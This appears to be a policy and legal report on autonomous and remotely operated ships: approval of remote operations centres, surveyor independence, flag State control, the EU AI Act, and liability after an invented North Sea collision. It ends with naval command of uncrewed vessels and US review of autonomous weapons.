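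When a second ship joins a centre, the optional review of the first approval will usually be necessary, because the applicant probably measured the operators' response times when they had only one ship to watch.

A ROC that loses its certificate for one ship does not automatically lose its certificates for the others. Suppose a centre operates four ships under one flag and two under another, and the first flag State withdraws the centre's certificate for one ship after a failed takeover. That State should review the ship's safety certificate and the centre's certificates for the other three ships under its flag. The Code does not require it to tell the second flag State, although the same operators may be watching that State's two ships. States that approve the same centre's watchkeeping plan should agree to notify each other when they withdraw a certificate.

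The ship may continue under another ROC on its approved list. If there is none, it needs a crew or has to stay in port. A flag State that withdraws a certificate while the ship is at sea should first establish who will take control.

### Who should sit on the reviewing bodies?

Under the Code, people "with relevant expertise as required by the Administration" should carry out the risk assessment. For details, IMO refers to the section on design teams in a circular about alternative designs for ship structures, machinery and life-saving equipment. The Code does not list the professions the team needs. It is more specific about testing, where remote operators should take an active part in realistic scenarios before the systems are certified.

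The method of analysis affects which experts a team needs. Neurohr and colleagues describe several methods. Failure mode and effects analysis traces the causes and consequences of possible failures. System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe commands, which can occur even when every component works. SHERPA breaks an operator's job into small tasks and predicts the mistakes possible in each. Engineers who used only failure mode and effects analysis would probably find a broken radar but could miss an operator who wrongly thinks a colleague has control.

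These teams have little published research to draw on. Neurohr and colleagues cite a literature review that found only two studies of risk on automated ships that explicitly addressed communication with a ROC. They propose a shared database of hazards for a generic ROC, so that teams don't have to start from nothing with each new pairing of ship and ROC. This would save time, but a hazard missing from the database could also be missing from every approval that relies on it.

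A good team would include people who ask different questions:

| Expertise | A question this person might ask |
|---|---|
| Master or navigator | Will other ships understand this manoeuvre? |
| Remote operator | Can I tell who has control while two alerts are sounding? |
| Human-factors specialist | How long do takeovers take at four in the morning? |
| Software specialist | What did the last update make worse? |
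| Cyber security specialist | What can an intruder do with one stolen login? |
| Rescue coordinator | How does an exhausted person get aboard? |

The rescue coordinator need not attend every meeting, but should review the rescue plan and see it tested.

Such a team could still miss risks to people unconnected with the ship. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), a legal analysis based on a late draft, finds that the Code deals mainly with risks to the ship's systems and neglects the risks those systems create for coastal States. Friedman suggests that if a ship's sensors accidentally collect sensitive information, its passage through territorial waters might no longer count as "innocent", and the coastal State could object to it. This is doubtful, because the UNCLOS clauses she cites cover acts "aimed at" collecting information or interfering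 with communications. But a navy may well be unhappy about a ship that films its harbour every night and sends the images abroad, so the applicant should ask the coastal State about this before the first voyage.

Hiring independent experts takes time and money. In an invented example, six experts who each spend ten days on one ship at €1,000 a day would cost €60,000, which is small for a large container ship but a serious expense for a 24-metre survey vessel. A smaller panel would be reasonable for a small craft in a restricted area, and IMO allows the level of detail to vary with complexity, novelty and risk.

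Suppliers may also refuse to show their source code to an expert who might later work for a competitor. The panel does not need the code for most purposes. Its members can sign a confidentiality agreement and run their own scenarios on the supplier's simulator, which shows what the software does but not always why it does it.

Unions have an interest in keeping crews on board, so a seafarers' representative might oppose even a safe design. But the applicant has the opposite interest and writes most of the documents. Governments, shipowners and seafarers review the Maritime Labour Convention together in one committee, which is a precedent for including seafarers. Their representative could have a seat and the right to publish a dissent, but no veto.

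The team that assesses the risks needs the Company's and supplier's engineers. The people who review its work should take no money from either.

### Surveyors whom the Company pays

A Company normally chooses its classification society, pays for the surveys and can move to a competitor if it finds the surveyors too strict. IMO's mandatory code for recognized organizations limits this conflict of interest by barring these organizations from designing, building or operating what they certify. Under EU law, they also must not depend substantially on one business for their revenue, and the European Commission assesses those it recognizes at least every two years. The EU tightened its rules after the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, weeks after its classification society had surveyed it.

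There is experimental evidence that these incentives matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so payment alone may not explain the result. A flag State could still copy the arrangement by choosing the surveyor, collecting the fee itself and repeating a few surveys each year.

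Independent review is harder for autonomous ships because so few people understand them. The same classification society may advise on a design and later judge it. ABS, for example, is a partner in the study of the Polaris ore carrier and will also assess the concept's safety. Early advice can improve a design, but different people should then approve it.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of basing an approval on the maker's assumptions about people. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize and counter such a fault within seconds, and its employees had done part of the certification work on behalf of the US regulator. For the same reason, a flag State should see takeover times measured by someone other than the applicant.

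### Flag States and effective control

Article 94 of UNCLOS requires every State to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. A qualified surveyor must examine each ship before registration and at appropriate intervals afterwards. The State may delegate the survey but remains responsible for it. As da Luz reads the article, whether the State's control is effective or merely formal depends partly on whether the master has the practical means to act. A State could not establish this by checking certificates alone.

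Other States can do little about a flag State that fails in this duty. If they have clear grounds to believe that it is not exercising proper control, they may report the facts to it, and it must then investigate. In *M/V "Saiga" (No. 2)* (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other States cannot use the requirement of a genuine link between ship and flag to challenge a ship's registration.

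Many States earn fees from foreign owners who register ships with them. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together hold more than 40% of the world's tonnage. A Company that objects to hiring a second operator can therefore ask another State to register its ship. This competition does not necessarily lower standards, because port inspectors check ships from badly performing flags more often, so a flag's good record saves owners time. But flag States have hardly any record with autonomous ships yet.

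IMO audits its member States about every seven years, using auditors from other countries. The audits, mandatory since 2016, cover how a State implements treaties such as SOLAS, including how it supervises its recognized organizations. They do not check compliance with a voluntary code. The mandatory version is planned for 2032, so a State could approve autonomous ships for more than five years before an auditor had to assess its work against the new rules.

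A ROC in a third country is harder to inspect. The flag State has jurisdiction over the ship and its master, but the centre is on another State's territory, where foreign officials cannot enter at will. Norway's study of jurisdiction examined this problem, among other issues. The flag State can make access, including visits without notice, a condition of the ROC certificate, and withdraw the certificate if the centre refuses. This gives it power over the Company, but does not help if the host government keeps the inspectors out. The model certificate allows the centre's location to be a "physical address or other", which suits a centre on board a support ship, but inspectors still need to know where to find it.

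### What can a port inspector check?

Under SOLAS, port State inspectors accept a valid certificate unless they have clear grounds to believe that the ship or its equipment does not match it. On a conventional ship they can also question the crew and watch a fire drill, but an uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to question.

An inspector can still examine the hull, the sensors and the towing gear, and check that the ship correctly displays which location has control. The inspector could ask the remote operations centre to lower the anchor or start a fire pump, and watch whether the equipment responds. IMO also expects the centre to be able to share the ship's certificates, and the Company to keep records showing that it has complied with the manning documents. A video call to the centre would let the inspector compare those records with the people on watch.

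An inspector who goes aboard counts as a person on board, just as a pilot does, so the Company would need a master available at every port where an inspection is likely.

A port State inspector has no authority over a remote operations centre (ROC) abroad. Port State control covers ships in port, so even the country where the centre is located would need separate legal powers to inspect it on a port's behalf. For now, an inspector who suspects that the centre is understaffed can ask the flag State to investigate, but the flag State itself approved the staffing.

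### How far does the EU AI Act reach?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, resisting over-reliance on it and being able to stop it. These duties do not apply directly to marine equipment, because article 2(2) excludes high-risk systems in products covered by a group of older laws, including the EU's Marine Equipment Directive, from most of the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements, including human oversight, into account when it sets technical specifications for marine equipment that uses AI as a safety component.

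The Directive covers equipment on board EU ships, such as radar, that international conventions require a flag State to approve. Navigation software covered only by the voluntary MASS Code probably falls outside it for now, and a control desk ashore falls outside it because it is not on board. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components for managing road traffic but none for shipping. The software that steers an autonomous ship may therefore not be subject to a human-oversight duty under either law.

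Software that manages the operators is more likely to fall under article 14. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors workers' performance or assigns tasks according to their individual behaviour. A program that tracks each operator's alertness and assigns the next ship to the most alert one could qualify as high-risk. The EU would then regulate supervision of that program more strictly than supervision of the ship's autopilot.

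According to the National Law Review, amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The delay alone does not bring marine equipment under article 14. But the division between the Act and the product laws dates from the original 2024 text, so a Company should check the amended version before relying on that division.

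### The experience-building phase

IMO wants the voluntary years to produce evidence for the mandatory version of the Code. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), States will submit data on how they implement the Code, and IMO will use the data to identify needed changes. The Coast Guard expects the Maritime Safety Committee to finalize the framework for this process in December 2026. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* mentions only the return of the working group that will develop it. Until the Committee meets, States have no agreed list of what to record.

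Even if the Committee settles the framework in December, States will have only about a year before work on the mandatory version begins in 2028. Ships that enter the approval process now may spend much of that year in testing. Another IMO experience-building phase, for guidelines on underwater noise, has already proved too short. It began in 2024 and was planned to last three years, but MarineLink's *IMO Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction Holds 12th Session* reports that the sub-committee responsible asked for two more years to deal with the remaining gaps.

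Da Luz argues that the phase should test whether human control works, not just count voyages without casualties. A thousand voyages without a serious accident would show, at 95% confidence, only that the accident rate is below about 0.3% per voyage, and conventional ships probably do much better than that. Failed takeovers and near misses happen more often than accidents, so a small fleet can provide useful evidence about them sooner.

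For each ship, States could record the hours spent in each mode of operation and how many other ships the operator was watching. They could also record every takeover, with the time available and the time used, and every entry into a fallback state. States also need to record details of the approvals, such as which tests a ship failed at first, which updates led to a new survey and how often a flag State refused an application. Without these approval records, IMO would learn how the approved ships performed but little about how carefully States had approved them.

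Companies and flag States would be reporting on their own decisions, and a Company that reported honestly could look worse than its rivals. IMO could publish the results without names and have independent analysts check a sample of the reports against the ships' logs. To make those checks possible, the framework would have to require Companies to keep the relevant logs for longer than the Code's 30-day minimum.

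## Who answers after an accident?

Several people and businesses may have to answer for the same accident, in up to four ways. Safety investigators ask why it happened, licensing authorities decide whether an officer keeps their certificate, criminal courts punish offenders, and civil courts order compensation.

| Kind of answerability | Where it is decided | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | Investigation authority of the flag State or another State with an interest | Report and safety recommendations |
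| Professional discipline | Authority that issued the certificate | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
| Criminal liability | Criminal courts of a State with jurisdiction | Fine or prison |
| Civil compensation | Civil courts or arbitrators, often where the claimant has had the ship arrested | Payment, mostly by insurers |

The Code leaves civil and criminal liability to national law and other treaties. It covers the master's responsibility for operating the ship safely, which da Luz distinguishes from legal liability for damage. He expects practice under the Code to influence what administrations and the industry treat as reasonable. A claimant might therefore argue that ignoring a provision is evidence of the Company's negligence, even though the provision uses only the word "should".

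### A collision in the North Sea

In this invented example, a container ship of 5,000 gross tonnage is crossing the North Sea with nobody on board, outside any State's territorial waters. It flies the Norwegian flag, and its Norwegian owner is also the Company. A Dutch ROC company operates it from Rotterdam. The master there, Costa, is Portuguese, and the remote operator on watch, Bakker, is Dutch. A German supplier made the navigation software.

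The software detects a Danish fishing boat three nautical miles away, crossing slowly from port. The boat is hauling its nets, so under rule 18 of the collision regulations the ship has to keep out of its way. But the software classifies the boat as an ordinary motor vessel, which would have to give way to the ship under rule 15, so the ship holds its course.

The vessels are closing at 12 knots. Twelve minutes later they are 0.6 miles apart, the boat has not given way, and the software alerts Bakker. Impact is three minutes away and the ship needs 90 seconds to turn clear, so he has 90 seconds to act. He is talking to a traffic service about another ship and turns to the alert after 50 seconds. He then needs 60 more to understand the situation and order a turn. The override works, but his order comes 20 seconds too late. The boat sinks, one fisherman dies and another is badly hurt.

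Everyone involved can point to somebody else:

| Party | Case against it | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Costa, the master | She accepted command although her operator was also watching another ship | The flag State had approved this, and nobody called her |
| Bakker, the remote operator | He left an alert unanswered for 50 seconds | The other call was also his job, and the alert came late |
| The Company | It accepted an alert setting that left 90 seconds | The software had passed its tests |
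| The ROC company | It gave one operator two ships | The watchkeeping plan allowed it |
| The software supplier | Its software mistook the boat and then waited twelve minutes | The Company knew the software's limits and chose the setting |
| Norway, the flag State | It approved the staffing without testing overlapping calls | It relied on the Company's evidence |

### The safety investigation

IMO's Casualty Investigation Code, which is mandatory under SOLAS, requires an investigation because somebody died. Norway would normally lead it or agree that another state should, and Denmark could take part. The Netherlands could probably join, since the best evidence is in Rotterdam.

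In the UK, *The Merchant Shipping (Accident Reporting and Investigation) Regulations 2026* make preventing future accidents the only objective of such an investigation, which does not determine liability. Anything the Chief Inspector of Marine Accidents publishes is inadmissible in proceedings about liability unless a court orders otherwise, though the Chief Inspector can consent to the use of a published technical analysis. Witnesses have less reason to stay silent if their answers are unlikely to be used to convict them.

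These protections cover a remote operations centre less well than a ship. The Chief Inspector may give the police certain evidence that they would be entitled to collect themselves. That evidence includes recordings from "other recording systems" but not data from a voyage data recorder, which the Regulations define as equipment installed on a ship. The police could therefore probably get a voice recording from a remote operations centre more easily than one from a ship's bridge.

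The master and the owner must preserve evidence after a reportable accident, and "owner" includes anyone who manages the ship. A software supplier does not have this duty until the Chief Inspector serves a notice on it. The Code's minimum storage period is 30 days, so investigators should serve that notice in the first week.

Investigators can also decide not to investigate many accidents involving today's uncrewed craft. The UK Government's consultation paper for the Regulations, *Reform of Statutory Instrument 2012 No. 1743*, explains that investigation is mandatory only for very serious casualties involving UK passenger ships and cargo ships above 500 gross tonnage that trade internationally, and discretionary for smaller and domestic vessels.

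### What investigators have published

No authority appears to have published a final report on an accident involving a commercial autonomous or remotely operated vessel. The most relevant investigation concerns a collision on 19 September 2025 between the *Iceni Legend*, a 23-metre vessel that carries technicians to wind farms, and X-18, an uncrewed survey vessel, at the Greater Gabbard wind farm off eastern England. Riviera (2025) reports that Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) opened the investigation, and that X-18 was one of 31 uncrewed vessels run by the survey company XOcean. British rules require at least an interim report within twelve months of notification, so one was due around September 2026.

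CHIRP's confidential report *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes a similar accident. The crewed vessel was heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew did not see the low uncrewed craft, which sank immediately. The report does not name the vessels, so this may be the same collision. CHIRP considers the crew's failure to detect the craft the primary cause and questions whether they were using radar properly.

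CHIRP notes that the duty to keep a lookout applies to every vessel, but it does not describe what the remote operator saw or did. The uncrewed craft may also have had time to avoid the collision. Its sensor data and the ROC's recordings could show whether it did, and an official investigation should obtain both.

### Certificates

Under article 97 of UNCLOS, only the State that issued a master's certificate can withdraw it, even if the holder is not one of its nationals. If Costa holds a Portuguese certificate, Norway can stop her from commanding Norwegian ships but cannot cancel the certificate. If Norway accepted a shore-based qualification from Bakker instead of an STCW certificate, no treaty determines who can suspend it or who has to tell other flag States, so he could lose his post in Rotterdam and start at another centre a month later.

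### Who pays for the boat and the injuries?

Norway, Denmark and many other States are parties to a 1910 convention on collisions, under which liability depends on fault. If both vessels are at fault, their owners split the cost of the property damage in proportion to each vessel's fault. The ship broke rule 18, but the fishermen may have been too busy with the nets to keep a lookout. Suppose a court puts 80% of the fault on the ship, the boat was worth €600,000 and the ship needs €100,000 of repairs. The shipowner owes 80% of €600,000, or €480,000, and the boat's owner owes 20% of €100,000, or €20,000. The shipowner pays the difference, €460,000.

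The owners of the two vessels are jointly liable for death and injury, so the dead fisherman's family can claim the full amount from the shipowner, who can then recover a share from the boat's owner.

The convention refers to the fault of a vessel, but courts generally look for a person's negligence. Here several people may have been negligent, including Bakker and whoever chose the alert setting. The family's claim is harder if the software failed in a way that no reasonable person could have prevented, because the convention leaves losses from an accidental collision with those who suffered them.

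Shipowners have tried this defence with simpler machinery. In *The Merchant Prince* (1892), a ship's steering chain jammed and the ship hit another anchored in the Mersey. The English Court of Appeal held the owner liable because new chain was known to stretch and the owner could have guarded against it. By the same reasoning, a Company that knows its software confuses fishing boats with other vessels could hardly call this collision an accident.

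#### Does the owner answer for people ashore?

A shipowner is normally liable for the negligence of the master and crew at work. The same should apply to a remote operator the owner employs, even though he works in an office. Bakker, however, works for another business, and English law does not usually make a client liable for an independent contractor's employees. The IMO definition of a remote operator covers people "employed or engaged" to operate the ship, so it includes Bakker, but it does not determine who pays for his mistakes.

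The owner would probably still be liable. Under the 1910 convention, a ship is liable for a collision caused by its pilot, even a compulsory one, and a pilot is rarely the owner's employee. A court could easily extend that reasoning to someone who steers the ship from Rotterdam. Norway's Maritime Code is clearer, since it makes the shipowner liable for the master, the crew, the pilot and others who work in the ship's service. English law could adopt the same wording. The owner could then recover some of the money through its contract with the ROC company.

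#### A ceiling for owners

Shipowners can usually cap what they pay. The 1996 Protocol to the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims, as amended, bases the cap on the ship's tonnage and sets it in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth somewhat under $1.50. For property claims, the cap starts at 1.51 million SDR and rises by 604 SDR for each ton between 2,001 and 30,000. The cap for death and injury claims is twice as high. For a 5,000-ton ship, the caps are about 3.3 million SDR for property and 6.6 million SDR for death and injury.

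Claims from a collision with one fishing boat are unlikely to exceed either figure, but claims from a collision with a tanker or a ferry could. The cap then protects the owner, the charterer, the manager, the operator and anyone for whose acts they are responsible, which probably includes Costa, Bakker and the ROC company. To break the cap, a claimant must prove that the party itself intended the loss, or acted recklessly knowing that such a loss would probably result. A Company that ignored one complaint about overloaded operators would almost certainly keep the cap.

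The German supplier is probably outside this group and so has no cap on its liability. After a large accident, claimants who have used up the owner's limit will therefore look closely at the software.

#### Can the family sue the software supplier?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. A claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the supplier was careless.

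The injured fisherman and the dead man's family could claim under the directive. The boat's owner could not claim for the boat, and the shipowner could not claim for its repairs, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. Both owners would need a contract with the supplier or proof of negligence.

Proving a defect in software can be expensive, so the directive lets a court order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The supplier cannot reduce the fisherman's compensation by arguing that Bakker was slow, although it can try to recover part of the money from others. The supplier also remains responsible for defects introduced by updates it controls.

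The supplier's best defence is that the software was as safe as people were entitled to expect. If the supplier warned in its documents that the cameras often miss nets, it could argue that the Company should have set an earlier alert. But the fisherman never saw those documents, and he was entitled to expect the ship to avoid him. The family would also have to show that an EU country's law applies to a collision outside territorial waters.

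#### The flag State and its surveyors

A claim against Norway would be difficult because courts are reluctant to make regulators pay for accidents that better supervision might have prevented. Denmark could complain that Norway had failed in its duties under UNCLOS, but that would be a dispute between governments and would not directly compensate the family.

A recognized organization is easier to sue. After the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people, survivors and relatives sued its Italian classification society in Genoa. The society claimed immunity because it had certified the ship for Panama. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that such work brings immunity only if it involves exercising public powers. The claimants still had to prove their case. In an earlier case, *The Nicholas H* (1995), the House of Lords had rejected a cargo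 owner's negligence claim against another society.

### When the master goes to prison

On 10 March 2025 the Portuguese-flagged container ship *Solong* struck an anchored American tanker, the *Stena Immaculate*, off the Humber at about 16 knots. Mark Pernia, an able seaman on the *Solong*, died. The *Solong*'s master, Vladimir Motin, was keeping watch alone on the bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites "Complacency and Arrogance"* (2026). In February 2026 a London jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison (Baker, *R v Vladimir Motin*, 2026).

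The Crown Prosecution Service called the negligence "truly, exceptionally bad", which is close to the legal test that ordinary carelessness does not meet. In a separate ruling on culpability, Baker had to establish what had happened on the bridge that morning, because the prosecution alleged a blatant disregard for a very high risk of death. gCaptain reported that safety investigators from Britain, the United States and Portugal examined the accident separately from the criminal case.

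Broomhall, in *A landmark moment for maritime criminal accountability*, sees the conviction as a turning point. The conviction is weaker evidence about remote masters, because Motin was keeping the watch himself and the court did not punish him simply for being master. To convict Costa, prosecutors would have to show that her own conduct was grossly negligent, for example that she knew Bakker could not cope and did nothing. On the facts above, a manslaughter conviction looks unlikely for either Costa or Bakker.

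The master is still the easiest person to charge. The law gives the master personal duties, the log has one name in it, and a jury can understand a decision made in a few minutes. People at several businesses made the decisions that left Bakker with 90 seconds, over a period of months. Britain's offence of corporate manslaughter requires a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part. That is hard to prove when an engineer chose the alert setting and a roster clerk assigned the second ship.

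Lesser offences can apply to more people. Under British regulations, if a vessel breaks the collision rules, the owner, the master and anyone responsible for the vessel's conduct at the time can each be guilty of an offence, unless they took all reasonable precautions. The Merchant Shipping Act 1995 makes it an offence for a master or seaman to endanger a ship through misconduct, but only while that person is on board or in the ship's immediate vicinity. As worded, the offence covers neither Costa nor Bakker, since both work in Rotterdam.

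### Which country can prosecute?

In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, sank a Turkish ship on the high seas. Turkey prosecuted the French watch officer, and the international court in The Hague allowed the prosecution. States later reversed that result by treaty. Under article 97 of UNCLOS, only the flag State or the person's own State may prosecute the master or "any other person in the service of the ship" over a collision on the high seas. The rule also applies in the exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast.

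Norway or Portugal could therefore prosecute Costa, and Norway or the Netherlands could prosecute Bakker. Denmark could prosecute neither, although its fisherman died. Read literally, the article also bars the Netherlands from prosecuting Costa, although she acted entirely in Rotterdam. Dutch prosecutors might argue that the article was meant for people at sea and does not limit a State's power to prosecute conduct on its own territory. No court appears to have decided this.

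The article probably does not protect the supplier's engineers, because they are hardly in the ship's service. The ROC company's roster manager is a borderline case. So the Netherlands might be free to prosecute the manager who assigned the second ship but not the master who accepted it.

If the collision had happened in Danish territorial waters, Denmark could probably have applied its own criminal law, but it would still have had to take custody of Costa. British police could arrest Motin because rescuers brought him ashore in England. A master in Rotterdam need never enter the country where somebody died, so Denmark would need the Netherlands to surrender her and hand over the recordings. That is routine within the EU, but it may be impossible if the ROC is in a country that does not extradite its own nationals. A flag State can reduce the problem by approving centres only in countries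 where it has working extradition and evidence agreements.

### Who should carry the responsibility?

The case for keeping one master responsible during the voyage is strong. Somebody must be able to order a turn without consulting anyone else, and other ships and rescuers need to know who is in charge. A person who expects to answer for a decision may also take more care over it. But these are reasons for one person to make the decisions, and it does not follow that the same person should take the blame for a badly designed alert or pay for a sunken boat.

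Companies and suppliers are better placed to prevent the collision in this example. Changing one setting would give every operator in the fleet more time, which punishing Bakker would not do. Holding them responsible, rather than the operator, also avoids making the operator what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. CHIRP raises a related concern in its report on a disabled uncrewed vessel that was left adrift, asking whether the owners accepted a higher risk simply because nobody was on board. British road law already goes some way towards protecting the operator. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat has immunity from many driving offences while an authorised system is driving.

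The main objection is that when several businesses share responsibility, their contracts can leave none of them answerable. A supplier that fears unlimited claims may also refuse to discuss known faults. Some operators will be grossly careless even with a good system and plenty of time, so giving everyone ashore immunity would go too far.

Under strict liability, the owner would pay for damage its ship caused without anyone having to prove fault, and could then seek to recover the money from the ROC company or the supplier. Shipping has used this model for oil pollution since the 1970s, with compulsory insurance. A similar convention for hazardous cargoes should enter into force in November 2027, according to LISCR (2026), which runs Liberia's ship registry. States adopted its first version in 1996, so a new liability treaty for autonomous ships could take decades.

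It is also hard to decide which collisions strict liability should cover. If it applied only while software was steering, the fisherman's family would have to prove that the software, not Bakker, had control at the moment of impact. Covering every collision involving a ship that sails without a crew would be simpler, but the family of a man killed by a conventional ship would then have the harder claim. For collisions between ships, States would probably have to amend or leave the 1910 convention, which bases liability on fault. A strict liability claim is also worth little if the owner is uninsured, and LISCR reports that governments at IMO are worried about ships with inadequate or fraudulent cover.

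The best arrangement is probably to hold shipowners strictly liable for death and injury outside the ship, require them to insure against that liability, and keep fault as the test for property damage. Criminal law should continue to require gross negligence by the individual, and prosecutors should examine the roster and the alert settings before they charge anyone on watch.

### The Legal Committee's work

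IMO's Legal Committee is the natural place to negotiate such changes, but it has not begun drafting any. In 2021 it finished reviewing its own conventions, including those on liability, and concluded that they could accommodate autonomous ships without major changes. It also identified unsettled points, such as the role of the master and the status of a remote operator. According to IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025), the committee revised its road map for this work in March 2025.

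The Committee adopted another revised road map in April 2026, with minor updates. LISCR reports that the Committee rejected a proposal to form a working group at its next session, considering it premature because the Maritime Safety Committee had not yet finished the Code. The Code was adopted a month later, so that reason no longer applies. One view in the debate was that autonomous ships must not weaken the legal link between a ship and its flag State, which bears directly on masters in other countries.

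The same session also discussed seafarers whom States detain on suspicion of crimes. IMO and the International Labour Organization already have guidelines on their fair treatment, and delegations wanted governments to apply them before writing more rules. In *Legal Committee (LEG 113)*, IMO's Secretary-General, Dominguez (2026), called for an end to the "unfair criminalization" of seafarers. The Committee could usefully confirm that the guidelines cover remote operators, since an operator like Bakker may never have been to sea.

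## How do navies keep command over uncrewed vessels?

A navy keeps command of an uncrewed vessel by making a commissioned officer responsible for it, wherever that officer is. Someone more senior may hold the authority to fire its weapons. The MASS Code does not cover warships or other government ships on non-commercial service, so the law of the sea, national directives and military orders govern them instead. The collision regulations, including the lookout rule, still apply to them.

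### Can a ship with nobody aboard be a warship?

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a State's armed forces and bears the external marks of its nationality. It must be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list, and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". Much of this wording goes back to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships. Governments wanted anyone fighting at sea to answer to a State and not be a privateer.

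Warship status matters most in war, because under the traditional law of naval warfare only warships may attack or capture enemy ships. It matters less for immunity, because other States may not board or seize a government ship on non-commercial service even if it is not a warship.

Lawyers have proposed three ways to apply the article defining a warship to a vessel with nobody aboard. On the literal reading, "manned" means that people are on the ship, so an uncrewed vessel is a government ship with immunity but not a warship. On the second, people ashore can satisfy the article because it does not specify where the officer and crew must be. On the third, a small craft is part of the warship that launched it, like a ship's boat, but this reading does not cover a vessel that crosses an ocean alone.

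The second reading best fits the article's purpose, since an officer and a disciplined crew still answer to the State. But it becomes harder to apply as software takes over, because a person who glances at a screen once an hour is barely acting as a crew.

The US Navy favours the second reading. The 2022 edition of its legal handbook for commanders accepts that people can command and crew a warship remotely. The Royal Navy, by contrast, gives its uncrewed minehunting boats the prefix RNMB, for Royal Navy Motor Boat, rather than HMS.

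Other States need not accept a navy's view of an uncrewed craft's legal status. In December 2016 a Chinese warship picked up an American underwater glider in the South China Sea while a US survey ship was trying to recover it. The Pentagon claimed sovereign immunity for the glider. China called it an unidentified device and returned it five days later. The dispute did not settle whether such a craft is a ship, let alone a warship.

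A coastal State has few remedies against a foreign warship that breaks its laws. It can require the warship to leave the territorial sea immediately, and the flag State is responsible for any damage. An order to leave has no effect if nobody receives it, so a navy that claims warship status for an uncrewed vessel should make sure that the coastal State can reach the vessel's commander by radio.

### Who commands an American uncrewed vessel?

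Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for the command is "absolute", and delegating a task does not reduce it. The Navy groups its uncrewed surface craft into squadrons, each under a commissioned officer. One squadron, set up in San Diego in 2024, operates small drone boats. A single officer can therefore be responsible for many vessels. The IMO has not yet settled whether a civilian master can be too.

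The people controlling an uncrewed vessel may be ashore or on another ship. In 2021 the test vessel *Nomad* sailed more than 4,400 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California, almost entirely in autonomous mode. Sailors directed the mission from an operations centre ashore, although a small crew was on board. In later exercises, sailors controlled uncrewed vessels from crewed warships.

Contractors may maintain, test and even steer an uncrewed naval vessel, but they may not command it. US federal procurement rules reserve the command of military forces for the government, and Pentagon staffing policy does the same for combat. Putting contractors at the controls also weakens the vessel's claim to warship status, because article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a crew under military discipline. A sailor who disobeys an order can face a court-martial, while a contractor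 will usually risk only the loss of a job or a contract.

Command of a vessel does not automatically include authority to fire. Suppose a contractor steers an armed drone boat, a naval officer in the same room commands it, and a fleet commander overseas has kept the decision to fire its missiles. The officer can have the boat follow another vessel or break away, but has to ask the fleet commander before launching a missile.

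Self-defence complicates this division. American rules of engagement give commanders the right and the duty to defend their units, but an uncrewed boat has no lives aboard to protect. Mission orders should specify whether the officer may fire solely to save the boat.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, adds a check on the weapons themselves by requiring senior review of some systems. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

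Three senior officials review an autonomous weapon at each of two stages. The first review comes before formal development, when early design is finished and the department is about to commit to the system. The second comes before the department fields the weapon, or makes it available for operational use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
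| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Tests, training and displays have demonstrated this |
| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards and monitoring are in place, and engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

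All three must approve the weapon, so any one of them can block it. A working group of lawyers, testers, engineers and military planners supports them. Its members must all be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces, so the group has no outside experts.

The officials approve a weapon for particular missions, places and kinds of target. If any of these or the weapon's algorithms change substantially, it needs a new review. Commanders in the field must keep to the approved use. The review therefore sets limits in advance, as an operational envelope does, and the officials do not take part in decisions during an engagement.

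Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One exemption, added in 2023, covers weapons that defend a deployed uncrewed vessel against equipment rather than people, provided that an operator supervises them and can intervene. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption had made it easier to develop armed robots. It is also hard to tell at sea whether a target is only equipment, because an approaching speedboat may have somebody in it.

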